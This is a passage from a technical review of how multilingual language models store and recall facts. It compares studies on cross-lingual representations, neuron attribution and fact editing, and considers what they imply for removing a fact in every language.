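For English prompts, attention again played the largest part. For most other languages, the feed-forward layers of XGLM and EuroLLM contributed much more than they did for English, and they often produced the answer when no earlier attention update had done so. Causal tracing supports this, since restoring late feed-forward layers recovered much of the answer's score in all the multilingual models. A developer who disables the attention heads that extract "Paris" in English may therefore leave intact late feed-forward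 neurons that can produce "巴黎" in Chinese.

mT5 differed in two ways. Its decoder extracted the object mainly through cross-attention, the attention that carries information over from the encoder. The relation and the output language also reached the last token at about the same depth, between layers 15 and 21 for the relation and 15 and 19 for the language, so patching could rarely transfer one without the other. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this is because the decoder has the encoder's finished states available at every layer, and has no reason to collect the information in stages. In a left-to-right model, the states of earlier tokens keep changing from layer to layer, so the model learns to fetch each piece when it is most useful.

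### Whether language comes before content

Dumas and colleagues found that the output language comes before the concept, whereas Fierro and colleagues found that the relation comes before the output language. Both teams describe these orders as opposites, and Fierro's team attributes the difference to the task. If the last token's state is an instruction, a translation prompt's instruction is to translate into a particular language, so the output language is part of it from the start.

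The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tracked different kinds of content. Every prompt in the translation experiment had the same relation, so patching could not show when the relation arrived. The "concept" in that experiment was the word to be written, which corresponds to the object of a fact. In both studies, the output language arrived before that word or object, and in the experiments on facts, the relation arrived before the language.

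*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compared last-token states between languages in Llama-2 7B and a small version of BLOOM. States for different relations moved apart around layer 9, and states for different objects of the same relation did so from layer 12 in Llama-2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. States for the same fact in two languages clearly separated only at layer 28 in Llama-2 and layer 19 in BLOOM. The models may still choose the output language earlier, because similarity measures when a state starts to look like that language, and a state can contain a small signal to answer in Chinese long before it resembles a Chinese word. Patching can detect that signal much sooner than similarity can.

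Newer evidence suggests that a model may settle the output language in two steps. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction but badly in another, and copied last-token states from the successful translation into the failing one. As a control, they copied states from successful translations of other sentences. At layers 15 and 16, a state from a successful translation of any sentence into English switched the output to English. At layer 17, states from the same sentence began to do better than the control. The copied states did not switch the output to a specific language other than English until around layer 24.

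The sudden appearance of content at layer 17 was even clearer in a multiple-choice reading test. When the copied state came from the same question in a language where the model had answered correctly, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With states from other questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

Qian and Scherrer report the same order in two more models, so it is unlikely to be specific to Gemma. But the order was different in Llama-2, where the model settled on Italian before the concept. Dumas and colleagues also found a weaker "limone" phase in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that language and concept overlap more in those models. The exact order probably depends on the model and the task. All of these studies find that the final wording of the answer is specific to a language, which matters more for removing a fact than the exact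 order does.

### Where recall fails in weaker languages

So far, the evidence on facts comes mostly from successful recall. Failures show which steps a weaker language does not share with English.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages and studied cases where a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. In the middle layers, these failures looked much like successes, with the right answer rising in the lens's ranking. In the last layers, a wrong answer in the target language overtook it. For example, when Llama-2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its top word in the middle layers was "Ottawa", but it wrote "多伦多" (Toronto).

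To test whether the last layers cause such errors, the team bypassed them. For each language, they fitted a linear map from the state $h_n$ at a late layer to the final state $h_N$,

$$h_N \approx W h_n + b$$

using only facts that the model answered correctly. In Llama-2 the map started from layer 30. It raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%, and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Some errors therefore do arise in the step into the answer language. But the bypass removed only about 15% of the errors in each model, so either a linear map is too crude to repair the rest, or many of them begin earlier.

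Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Paths Not Taken* that most errors begin earlier, at least in a smaller model. They gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts for 477 facts in each of six languages, and it answered 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer appeared in English around layer 21 but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first under the lens.

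Part of the difference comes from how the teams chose their errors. Wang's team selected facts that the model stated correctly in English, which favours failures late in recall, while Lu's team counted every error. The lens may also have missed answers that the model did not represent as an English word.

Lu and colleagues then tried to repair the conversion step. They averaged the model's states on prompts that explicitly ask for a translation, subtracted its average state on factual prompts, and added the difference at layer 21:

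$$h \leftarrow h + (\bar h_{\text{translation}} - \bar h_{\text{recall}})$$

Among cases where the model had the right English answer internally, applying a vector raised the share with a correct final answer from 39.6% to 67.7%. The vector was the same for every fact and language, so it cannot have supplied the answers. The model must already have computed them but failed to output them.

The earlier failures seem to involve the relation. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top prediction at the last token for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Adding a second general-purpose vector at layer 3, taken from prompts with worked examples, raised that share and produced more correct English answers. Using both vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. So a prompt in another language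 may not fully activate a mechanism that the language shares with English.

Other failures begin with the subject. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on whether they could translate the subjects and objects of facts between languages. They compared this with consistency, defined for languages $a$ and $b$ as

$$\mathrm{CO}(a,b) = \frac{\text{facts correct in both } a \text{ and } b}{\text{facts correct in at least one of them}}$$

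Across pairs of languages, consistency correlated with how well models translated subjects (above 0.7) and objects (above 0.5). Adding the subject's English name to the prompt improved both accuracy and consistency, which suggests that some prompts fail because the model does not connect the foreign name to the right entity. The correlations alone would not show this, because models may just be better at everything in some languages.

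These failures make removal harder to test. *PolyFact* (2026) adds further examples of right answers that rank highly in English but poorly in the target language, and reports that training a model to answer consistently across languages reduces the problem. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) finds that going through other languages can bring out facts that ordinary questions in one language do not. So even a fact that a model never stated in Korean may survive a removal, and a different prompt, a steering vector or a little training could expose it.

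### What this predicts for a removal

Recall in the left-to-right models can be written, with some simplification, as

$$\text{answer} = F_{r,\ell}(z_s)$$

where $z_s$ is the state that the early layers build at subject $s$, and $F_{r,\ell}$ stands for the later steps that extract relation $r$ from it and write the result in language $\ell$.

Suppose a developer changes the early layers so that $z_{\text{France}}$ no longer contains anything about Paris. If prompts with "France", "Francia" and "法国" all depend on the changed weights, the removal should work in all three languages, because there is nothing left to extract. If the developer instead blocks $F_{\text{capital},\text{en}}$ from writing "Paris", the Spanish and Chinese steps can still extract the city from an intact $z_{\text{France}}$. That removal should work mostly in English, and it would only suppress the fact. Removing the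 relation before it is combined with the output language should also affect many languages, but the model would lose every other country's capital too.

Fierro and colleagues recommend that methods for editing facts target the late feed-forward layers as well as the early ones. To remove a fact this way, a developer would have to find the extraction step for each language, and the fact would still be accessible through any language they missed.

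The prediction for the subject stage is less certain than the one for extraction. Causal tracing found no clear early feed-forward site in XGLM, even in English, so it is unclear which of its weights a developer should change. The fact may also survive in a language if the model doesn't connect that language's name for the subject with the English name, particularly when the model learned the fact from text in that language.

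Even where the names connect, different early neurons may produce the similar states at "Germany" and "Alemania". A weight edit tests the prediction more directly, because it can change the answer to a Spanish prompt only if that prompt uses the edited weights.

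## Evidence that some facts are held in separate copies

A simpler test than editing weights is to compare which neurons are active when a model outputs the same fact in two languages. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, did this early on for multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer model that fills in blanks and was trained on Wikipedia text in 103 languages. On a dataset of 37,498 facts with prompts in 53 languages, mBERT completed only 19% of the facts correctly in English and about 9% on average across languages, so the neuron results cover only the minority of facts it completed correctly.

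### Active neurons in mBERT

For each correct answer, the team recorded the neurons' values at the blank and compared them with the average for other facts with the same relation. They counted the neurons that deviated most from this average as active. Because the comparison stays within one relation, a neuron that responds to every sentence about someone's workplace should not count as active.

When mBERT processed a prompt about where William Pitt the Younger used to work, its active neurons were similar in English and German, and also in Indonesian and Malay, but the English–German pattern differed from the Indonesian–Malay one. The model seemed to have at least two representations of this fact, each shared by a pair of languages.

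To measure overlap across many facts, the team took the 50 most active neurons in each of two languages and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in at least one. The average was 0.24, or about 19 shared neurons out of 50, and the figure for English and Chinese was 0.21. The same facts tended to be recalled in neighbouring languages such as Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, but neuron overlap didn't follow geography and seemed to depend mostly on the fact itself. For instance, English and Chinese had similar patterns of active neurons for some facts about Google's products, where the Chinese prompts also contain the word "Google".

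These results are only suggestive. A neuron can be active without contributing to the answer, so later studies switch neurons off to test their effect. The team also measured activity at the blank, where the model is preparing to write a word. Since the English and Chinese names of a city usually differ, some of the active neurons there would differ even if both languages used the same stored copy of the fact.

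Xu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *Language Representation Projection*, tested whether the language of a hidden state affects which neurons respond. They averaged mBERT's states over many Chinese sentences to get a Chinese vector, did the same for English, and shifted the states of Chinese prompts towards English at layer 4:

$$\hat h_{\text{zh}} = h_{\text{zh}} - v_{\text{zh}} + v_{\text{en}}$$

At layer 10, Xu and colleagues reversed the shift so that the model could answer in Chinese. The overlap between the neurons for the same relation in Chinese and English rose from 17.9% to 18.5%. But the overlap for different relations also rose, from 11.5% to 11.9%, so the part specific to the relation grew by only 0.2 points. Average accuracy outside English rose from 20.0% to 20.6% in mBERT and from 18.0% to 21.7% in a small version of BLOOM. Shifting the states towards English therefore only slightly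 changes which neurons the model uses. If the model did not use the English neurons for Chinese prompts only because the Chinese states differed from the English ones by a constant amount, the shift should have helped much more. The relation between the two languages' states may be more complicated, and Xu and colleagues call their mapping coarse.

### Tracing answers back to Wikipedia

Zhao and colleagues sorted facts into three types. A fact has separate copies if the neurons active for it differ between languages. If the neurons are similar, the fact is either shared or transferred. A shared fact appeared in the training data in both languages, and the model came to represent it in one place. A transferred fact appeared in only one language, but the model can also produce it in the other.

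They call separate copies "language-independent" because each language's copy is independent of the others. The term is easy to misread, especially because Xu and colleagues use it for neurons that several languages share.

The team could not distinguish shared facts from transferred ones by neuron activity, so it searched each language's Wikipedia for passages of up to 512 tokens containing both a fact's subject and its object. If mBERT answered correctly in Albanian but Albanian Wikipedia had no such passage, the model had presumably learned the fact from another language.

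Many of these cases were easy to guess, such as that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D, or that the native language of someone called Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean. Removing such facts left only a fraction of the cases as plausible transfers, such as the fact that the programme *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC. Albanian, Slovenian and Galician were among the languages that still had some.

Even this remainder probably overstates transfer. It includes, in Portuguese and Swedish, the fact that Jean-Baptiste-Claude Chatelain was born in Paris, which is a good guess from his French name. It also includes, in Afrikaans, the fact that London is the capital of the United Kingdom. The Afrikaans Wikipedia very likely mentions the two together, so the search for exact strings may have missed some passages. The method can also understate transfer, because a passage that mentions both names may not state the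 fact, and even if it does, the model may have learned the fact from English. The tracing supports the conclusion that transfer in mBERT was limited, but it cannot provide a reliable count of transferred facts.

### Why the same answer does not prove a common store

Suppose a model stores facts separately for each language and learns a fact in a language once it has appeared often enough in that language's training text. English and Chinese texts both often mention that Paris is the capital of France, so the model will answer correctly in both languages. It will fail in both on facts that are obscure everywhere. Its answers will therefore be quite consistent across languages, even though no stored fact is shared between them.

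Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, therefore measured consistency and sharing separately. For languages $a$ and $b$, they defined

$$C(a,b) = \frac{\text{facts correct in both } a \text{ and } b}{\text{facts correct in } a}$$

$$S(a,b) = \frac{\text{edits in } a \text{ that also take effect in } b}{\text{edits that succeed in } a}$$

To measure $S$, they took 500 facts that the model gave correctly in one language and edited its weights, one fact at a time, so that it gave a wrong answer. If an edit in English changes the model's answer for the capital of France to Rome, and the model also answers "罗马" (Rome) in Chinese, the edit has taken effect in Chinese. They did this for 13 languages in seven scripts, using three editing methods and several models with 7 billion parameters.

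In BLOOM, languages with different scripts agreed on 36% of facts on average, but edits made in one language carried over to the other in only 8.4% of cases. The gap was smaller between languages with the same script. In Mistral, a mainly English model, these languages agreed on 54.7% of facts on average, and edits carried over in 37.6% of cases. Languages in Cyrillic script agreed more with Latin-script languages than with one another, but edits carried over more often among the Cyrillic-script languages.

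The pattern is clearest in the results for Mistral with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting one feed-forward layer. Each row gives the language of the edit, and each column shows how often the new answer appeared in the column's language, averaged over several wordings.

| Edited in | English | French | Russian | Ukrainian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 42% | 10% | 8% | 1% |
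| French | 70% | 69% | 16% | 18% | 2% |
| Russian | 26% | 20% | 52% | 45% | 1% |
| Chinese | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 35% |

English edits took effect for only 66% of English wordings, so the 42% in French is about two-thirds of the English rate. Chinese edits worked for 35% of Chinese wordings but almost none in other languages, which weak editing alone does not explain. Fine-tuning gave lower figures throughout. It changed the answer to the edited English prompt in 98% of cases but worked for only 30% of English wordings and 15% of French ones. The ranking of language pairs is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage, and Ifergan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the results of different methods.

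Extra training in a second language did little to close the gap. In a version of Mistral with additional training in Hebrew and English, 10% of edits made in Hebrew carried over to English, and 6% of edits made in English carried over to Hebrew.

A low score on this test doesn't prove that the copies are separate, since an edit to the English route into a shared core would give the same result. The test also counts only the new answer. If an English edit destroyed "巴黎" (Paris) in Chinese without replacing it with "罗马" (Rome), the score would show no sharing, even though the edit had removed the fact. A high score between Latin-script languages may partly reflect spelling, since many names look the same in French and English. Years, which most languages write with the same digits, also transferred well, while writers' names and city names transferred less.

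The experiment shows that giving consistent answers across languages does not establish that a model keeps a fact in a shared store. Finding out whether the model has learned the fact twice requires knowing what its training data contained in each language.

### Following facts through training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, used OLMo-7B, a mainly English model whose developers published its training text and the versions saved during training. They tested it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, at points in training up to about 1.7 trillion tokens. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the object.

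The more often a fact appeared, the more likely the model was to answer correctly. By the end, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. The model learned most of the facts it would learn in English early, reaching about 80% accuracy after an eighth of the training that the team followed. We would expect this if the model mostly learned each fact separately in each language.

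The model also answered correctly on some rare facts. For each language, the team found the count that best separated known from unknown facts, then looked at the facts below that cut-off that the model still answered correctly. There were 190 in Greek, 238 in Korean and 296 in Chinese. The hidden states for these facts came to resemble those of their English versions more closely than did the states for rare facts that the model got wrong, which suggests transfer from English. This happened early in Arabic, Greek and Korean, where the model was already correct on over 60% of these facts within the first 5% of the training that the team followed, and then improved slowly or not at all. In Spanish, it kept improving for longer.

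The counts probably exaggerate how many facts transferred. The cut-off for Arabic was 3,485 documents, so a fact with 3,000 Arabic documents counted as rare, even though the model could well have learned it from Arabic. Many of the surprising successes also involved relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, which are easier to guess. Liu and colleagues also describe the transfer as limited in scale.

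To avoid guessing what a model had read, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages and inserted documents stating each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language, in every combination. They then fitted the accuracy in language $A$ to the number of exposures in both languages:

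$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B + \varepsilon$$

The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of reading a fact in the other language divided by the value of reading it in the language of the question. If the language of the text made no difference, the ratio would be 100%. The table gives the average over both directions.

| Languages | Model size | Value of a foreign exposure |
|---|---|---|
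| English and Arabic | 360M | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7B | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360M | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English | 360M | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English | 7B | −1.5% |

At 0.9%, 1,000 exposures to a fact in the other language have about the same effect as nine in the language of the question. The slightly negative values are noise around zero. The fit is linear, although each further exposure adds less than the one before, but this is very unlikely to make a large effect look this small.

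For the last two rows, the team gave every English token a duplicate with a different number. Half of the training text used the original tokens and half used the duplicates, so the model saw two languages with identical grammar, word order and style but no tokens in common. It still shared almost nothing between them. A model can therefore learn facts separately even when the languages don't differ in grammar or culture.

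These results are stronger evidence for separate copies than Ifergan's edits, because exposure to a fact in either language should strengthen a common store. However, the model may instead have failed to link an invented company's Arabic and English names, because nothing else in the training text connected them. Real entities appear in many other contexts that could help a model match their names.

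A study of real entities found more transfer, though most of the English knowledge still did not become available in Persian. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested a model that learned facts in English and then trained further without any Persian text about the entities. Its accuracy in Persian was 39.9% on the facts the study classed as transferred and 24.4% on the others, against a floor of 26.0%. The original English model showed almost no gap between the two groups, so the transferred facts were probably not just easier.

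### What decides between shared and separate storage

A model can form a second copy of a fact that is common in both English and Chinese text, because it can learn the fact separately from each language. If a fact appears almost only in English, any correct answer in Chinese must come from transfer or a guess. A famous fact is therefore probably harder to remove everywhere than an obscure one, though no study here tested removal directly.

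Frequency does not explain why a model sometimes shares a fact between two languages after reading it in both. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) studied this by training tiny models of about 2 million parameters on invented biographies. The two "languages" were sets of sentence patterns with no words in common, except that people, cities and years had the same names in both. The models learned the facts almost perfectly in the language of the training text, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

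The outcome depended on an early phase of training. Some models first grouped sentences by language, and these later failed to transfer facts. Others grouped them by meaning. The team measured this with the ratio

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the model's representations of the same fact in the two languages. Its correlation with accuracy in the other language was 0.97 for hidden states and 0.94 for gradients. The gradient result matters more for storage, because a gradient gives the change that an example makes to the weights. Similar gradients mean that the English and Spanish versions of a fact train much the same weights.

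Blum and colleagues identify two conditions that lead a model to separate its languages, one of which is that the language helps to predict the answer. For example, Spanish text may mention Spanish cities more often. When they added new facts to make each answer equally common in both languages, transfer improved, even though the number of facts that appeared in both did not increase. Adding the same facts in a way that widened the imbalance made transfer worse.

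The other condition is that the language is easy to recognise. In the team's experiments, models that read single characters transferred more when trained on all-lowercase text than on text in which one language used capitals. This would explain the effect of script, since a single Greek letter identifies the language, whereas Spanish and Italian take longer to tell apart. OLMo stopped improving early in Greek, as it did in Arabic and Japanese, even though Greek is related to English. It kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters.

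Gaber's results suggest that the model needed tokens with the same meaning in both languages, and that hiding the language wasn't enough. Writing Arabic in Latin letters left the value of a foreign exposure at −0.3%. Replacing each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised it to 12.6%. Shuffling the dictionary reduced it to 3.0%. These results could still be consistent with Blum's account, because Arabic in Latin letters is easy to tell from English, and the names in the tiny models had the same meaning in both languages.

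Shared names would supply such tokens in ordinary text. This is consistent with Zhao's finding about "Google" and with the broader transfer among Latin-script languages in OLMo, where the Catalan "Bulgària" and the Turkish "Bulgaristan" resemble the English name. In four recent open models, Blum and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 between a language's vocabulary overlap with English and how consistent its answers are with the English ones. A developer who removes a fact in English and then checks only French or Spanish is therefore testing the languages where the removal is most likely to work.

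Model size has a less certain effect. From 360 million to 7 billion parameters, the value of a foreign exposure rose more than sixfold for English and Arabic but stayed around zero for the two copies of English. The greater sharing of features that Lindsey and colleagues found in larger models may not extend to individual facts. Gaber and colleagues also point out that a larger model may be more accurate in every language because it learns each copy better, which would make the gap between languages look smaller without any more sharing. They tested only two sizes, both small by current standards, which is too few to show whether the rise for English and Arabic would continue.

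## Shared fact neurons and what happens when they are switched off

Zhao and colleagues found that some of the same neurons are active for a fact in English and in Chinese, but an active neuron may not contribute to the answer. If some neurons do contribute in both languages, switching them off might remove the fact from both. That depends on how researchers choose the neurons and on what else the model loses.

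### Scoring one neuron's part in an answer

The usual score comes from a method called integrated gradients. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of "Paris" when one feed-forward neuron has the activation $w$. On the prompt "The capital of France is", the neuron's actual activation is $\bar w$. The researcher also picks a baseline $w'$ to represent the neuron without information about the fact. The score is

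$$\mathrm{Attr} = (\bar w - w')\int_0^1 P'\big(w' + \alpha(\bar w - w')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The derivative $P'$ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation, and the integral averages it along the path from the baseline to the actual value. Using only the derivative at the actual value could be misleading. If the model already gives "Paris" a probability near 1, a small change in the activation hardly changes that probability, even if the neuron is the reason it is so high.

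When only one neuron varies, the formula reduces to $P(\bar w) - P(w')$. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 at the neuron's normal activation and 0.45 at the baseline, the score is 0.15. Gradients save time because a researcher can move all the neurons in a layer along the path together and score each one from the same few runs. The scores then add up to the layer's total effect, but a neuron's score may differ from the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

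Dai and colleagues used zero as the baseline. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) instead used the activation on a prompt with one word replaced by a meaningless marker. They repeated this for each word, added up each neuron's scores, and divided the sum by the total for its layer, so the final score is the neuron's share of what the layer contributes.

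### Intersecting the neurons of two languages

Chen and colleagues tested their method, AMIG, with English and Chinese prompts on mBERT and on mGPT, a multilingual model that generates text from left to right. For each language, AMIG selects the neurons whose score exceeds a set fraction of the highest score. The shared fact neurons are those it selects in every language.

The researchers tested the neurons by setting their activations to zero in one experiment and doubling them in another. For each experiment, they divided the average change in the right answer's probability by the average change for an unrelated fact. They then added the two ratios, so neurons with no special connection to the fact would score about 2.

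| Model and language of the test | Shared neurons | Neurons found in the other language | Both languages' neurons, one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | 2.36 | 2.14 | 3.80 |
| mBERT, Chinese | 7.18 | 2.29 | 4.09 |
| mGPT, English | 2.54 | 2.40 | 4.29 |
| mGPT, Chinese | 8.87 | 2.35 | 3.65 |

In Chinese, changing the shared neurons affected the targeted fact roughly four times as much as an unrelated one, but in English it affected the targeted fact only slightly more. The advantage over editing the two languages in turn, which Chen and colleagues stress, appeared only in Chinese. In English, editing in turn did better in both models.

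An intersection also misses more shared neurons as the number of languages grows. Suppose a neuron passes the threshold in 80% of cases, independently in each language. It would survive an intersection of two languages 64% of the time, but of seven languages only 21% of the time. A model may also answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another, so a neuron can be excluded because the Finnish prompt was awkwardly worded.

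### Rewarding even scores

Largely the same group addressed both problems with a method called MATRICE. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, collected 7,849 facts in English, French, Chinese, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean, with several wordings of each fact per language. For each neuron and language, they took the mean score across the wordings and subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation. They then combined the languages in the same way:

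$$S = \beta_1\,\mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_L) - \beta_2\,\mathrm{sd}(s_1,\dots,s_L)$$

With both weights set to 1, a neuron that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 in three languages has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so $S$ is 0.81. A neuron that scores 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0 has a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so $S$ is −0.08. The method therefore keeps the first neuron, which contributes in all three languages, and drops the second, which contributes almost entirely in one. Unlike an intersection, it does not discard a neuron for falling just short of a threshold in one language.

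However, the paper inserts a normalisation before this step, and the printed formula has an odd effect. For each neuron, it rescales the scores across languages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\bar s_j = \frac{s_j - \min_k s_k}{\max_k s_k - \min_k s_k}$$

This discards the size of the neuron's scores, as the first two neurons and a third, negligible one show:

| Raw scores | $S$ from raw scores | Scores after normalisation | $S$ after normalisation |
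|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 | 0.81 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1.0, 0.1, 0.0 | −0.08 | 1, 0.1, 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.002, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.001 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.20 |

The neuron that contributes almost nothing now ranks first. A neuron with exactly equal scores, the ideal shared fact neuron, would get no score because the formula would divide by zero.

The stated purpose is to allow for languages that the model knows less well. Rescaling all the neurons' scores within each language would do that without changing which neurons matter most, and the paper's outline of the procedure refers to normalising the score "for each language". The printed formula may therefore be a misprint. The selected neurons also had much larger effects than random ones, which would be surprising if the size of the scores had not affected the selection.

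The team also tested how much each part of the method contributes. Using just one wording of each question per language reduced the neurons' average effect by 13.5% to 17.5%, depending on the model. Replacing the score across languages with an intersection reduced it by 6.5% to 9.5%. Most of the gain seems to come from asking each question in several ways.

### Erasing facts in seven languages

Cao and colleagues erased a fact by setting the weights attached to each of its shared fact neurons to zero. The neuron then adds nothing to the hidden state, whatever the prompt is about. They tested the models in all seven languages and compared the results with those from erasing AMIG's neurons and random neurons. The table gives averages over the languages, in percent.

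| Model | Reliability: MATRICE | Reliability: AMIG | Reliability: random | Locality: MATRICE | Locality: AMIG | Locality: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 57.1 | 42.0 | 34.2 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 38.5 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 | 68.2 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| mBERT | 48.7 | 35.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |

The paper defines reliability as the share of prompts for which the edited model's top answer matches the target of the edit. That definition works for an edit that replaces "Paris" with "Rome", but erasure has no new answer to match. Since the team treats higher figures as better, reliability here most likely means the share of prompts where the model no longer gives the original answer. On that reading, Llama 3 stopped giving 68% of the targeted answers. Prompts that the model had already answered wrongly would also count as successes,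 unless the team excluded them.

The average also doesn't show how often a fact disappeared in all seven languages. In Llama 3, reliability ranged from 61.5% in Chinese to 81.2% in Finnish, so at most 61.5% of the facts can have disappeared in all seven. If the losses in different languages were independent, the share would be about 7%. They are probably not independent, and the true share could be anywhere between these two figures.

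Locality is the share of unrelated prompts to which the model gives the same top answer before and after the edit. For Llama 3 it was 10.1%, so about nine in ten unrelated answers changed, though not always to wrong ones. A developer who tried to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France this way would also change most of the model's other answers.

This greatly weakens the case that removing a fact once removes it in all languages. Enough general damage would make a model lose the capital of France in seven languages even if it stored seven separate copies. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute it to the number of neurons they had to edit. To remove a fact in many languages, they lower the threshold for selecting neurons, which also selects neurons that other facts need.

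The results for random neurons make the size of the damage harder to interpret. Random neurons have no special connection to the targeted facts, so switching them off should change targeted and unrelated answers about equally often. But in Llama 3, switching them off removed 41% of the targeted answers and changed 93% of the unrelated ones. The model may have been less certain about the unrelated prompts, or the two measures may count answers differently. The comparison between methods is more reliable. Switching off MATRICE's neurons removed 27 percentage points more of the targeted answers than switching off random neurons did, and changed slightly fewer of the unrelated ones, so MATRICE's scores contain some information about the fact.

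In three of the four models, AMIG's average reliability is the same to two decimal places as in a separate experiment on overwriting facts, although the results for individual languages differ. Such a match is unlikely in two different experiments, so the comparison with AMIG needs replication.

### How much of the damage belongs to the fact

Other studies report far less damage from switching off random neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) examined neurons that it links to transitions between the representation spaces of different languages. Switching off the top 1,000 of these made models much worse at exam questions in Japanese, Korean and French, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The random edits by Cao's team may have involved many more neurons, or their locality test may be unusually sensitive.

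*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) found that switching off neurons that languages share sharply raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, in all of those languages. The increase was often several orders of magnitude larger than when neurons exclusive to one language were switched off. Some shared neurons are evidently needed for almost any text, so a search for neurons that matter in every language will tend to find these as well as any that are specific to a fact.

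Random neurons are therefore too easy a comparison, and a better one is the neurons that the same method finds for a different fact. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) used this control in billion-parameter models that they trained on English and one other language each. They tested facts that a model answered correctly in both languages, excluding those whose answers are spelled the same in both, such as "Paris" in English and French. For each fact, they switched off the 100 highest-scoring neurons from one language at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell in the target language.

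Switching off 100 random neurons lowered the log-probability of the right answer by less than 0.02. Switching off the neurons of a different fact lowered it by 3 to 7, which divides the probability by about 20 to 1,100. Most neurons that look important for one fact must therefore be important for many.

To isolate the part specific to the fact, the team subtracted this general damage:

$$\mathrm{CTR}_{s\to t} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

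Here $d_{\text{cross}}$ is the damage in the target language $t$ from neurons found in the source language $s$, and $d_{\text{own}}$ is the damage from neurons found in the target language itself. The two $b$ terms are the damage from a different fact's neurons. Suppose English neurons lower the log-probability of a French answer by 7 and French neurons lower it by 10, while a different fact's English neurons lower it by 5 and its French neurons by 6. The ratio is $(7-5)/(10-6) = 0.5$, so the English neurons do half as much fact-specific damage as the French ones.

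In every language pair, switching off neurons from the other language did more damage than the control, but generally much less than switching off neurons from the test language. The ratio of cross-language to same-language damage depended on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. With a tokenizer covering 419 languages, the ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With one built for just the two languages in each pair, it was 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic. For German it rose from 0.51 to 0.61, and for Chinese there was no clear trend. Roughly half to two-thirds of the overall effect remained after the team accounted for model quality, so better models don't fully explain the increases.

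The ratio can rise even when neurons from the other language do less damage. In German, both kinds of damage shrank as the tokenizer improved, but the ratio rose because damage from the German neurons shrank more. The models are small, the team trained only one per configuration, and every pair includes English. Even so, this is better evidence for partly shared storage than the erasure test, because the control accounts for general damage. It also suggests that removing a fact based on its English neurons would miss more of what Arabic prompts use than of what German prompts use.

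### Facts that survive the loss of their neurons

A neuron can contribute to a fact in two languages without being necessary in either. Chen and colleagues found pairs of neurons where switching off one barely reduced the probability of the right answer, but switching off both reduced it a lot. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can perform the same function.

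For a set $\mathcal N$ of neurons that the method has found for a fact, a pair $a, b$ must satisfy

$$P(\mathcal N) - P(\mathcal N\setminus\{a\}) \le T_{\text{low}}, \qquad P(\mathcal N) - P(\mathcal N\setminus\{a,b\}) > T_{\text{high}}$$

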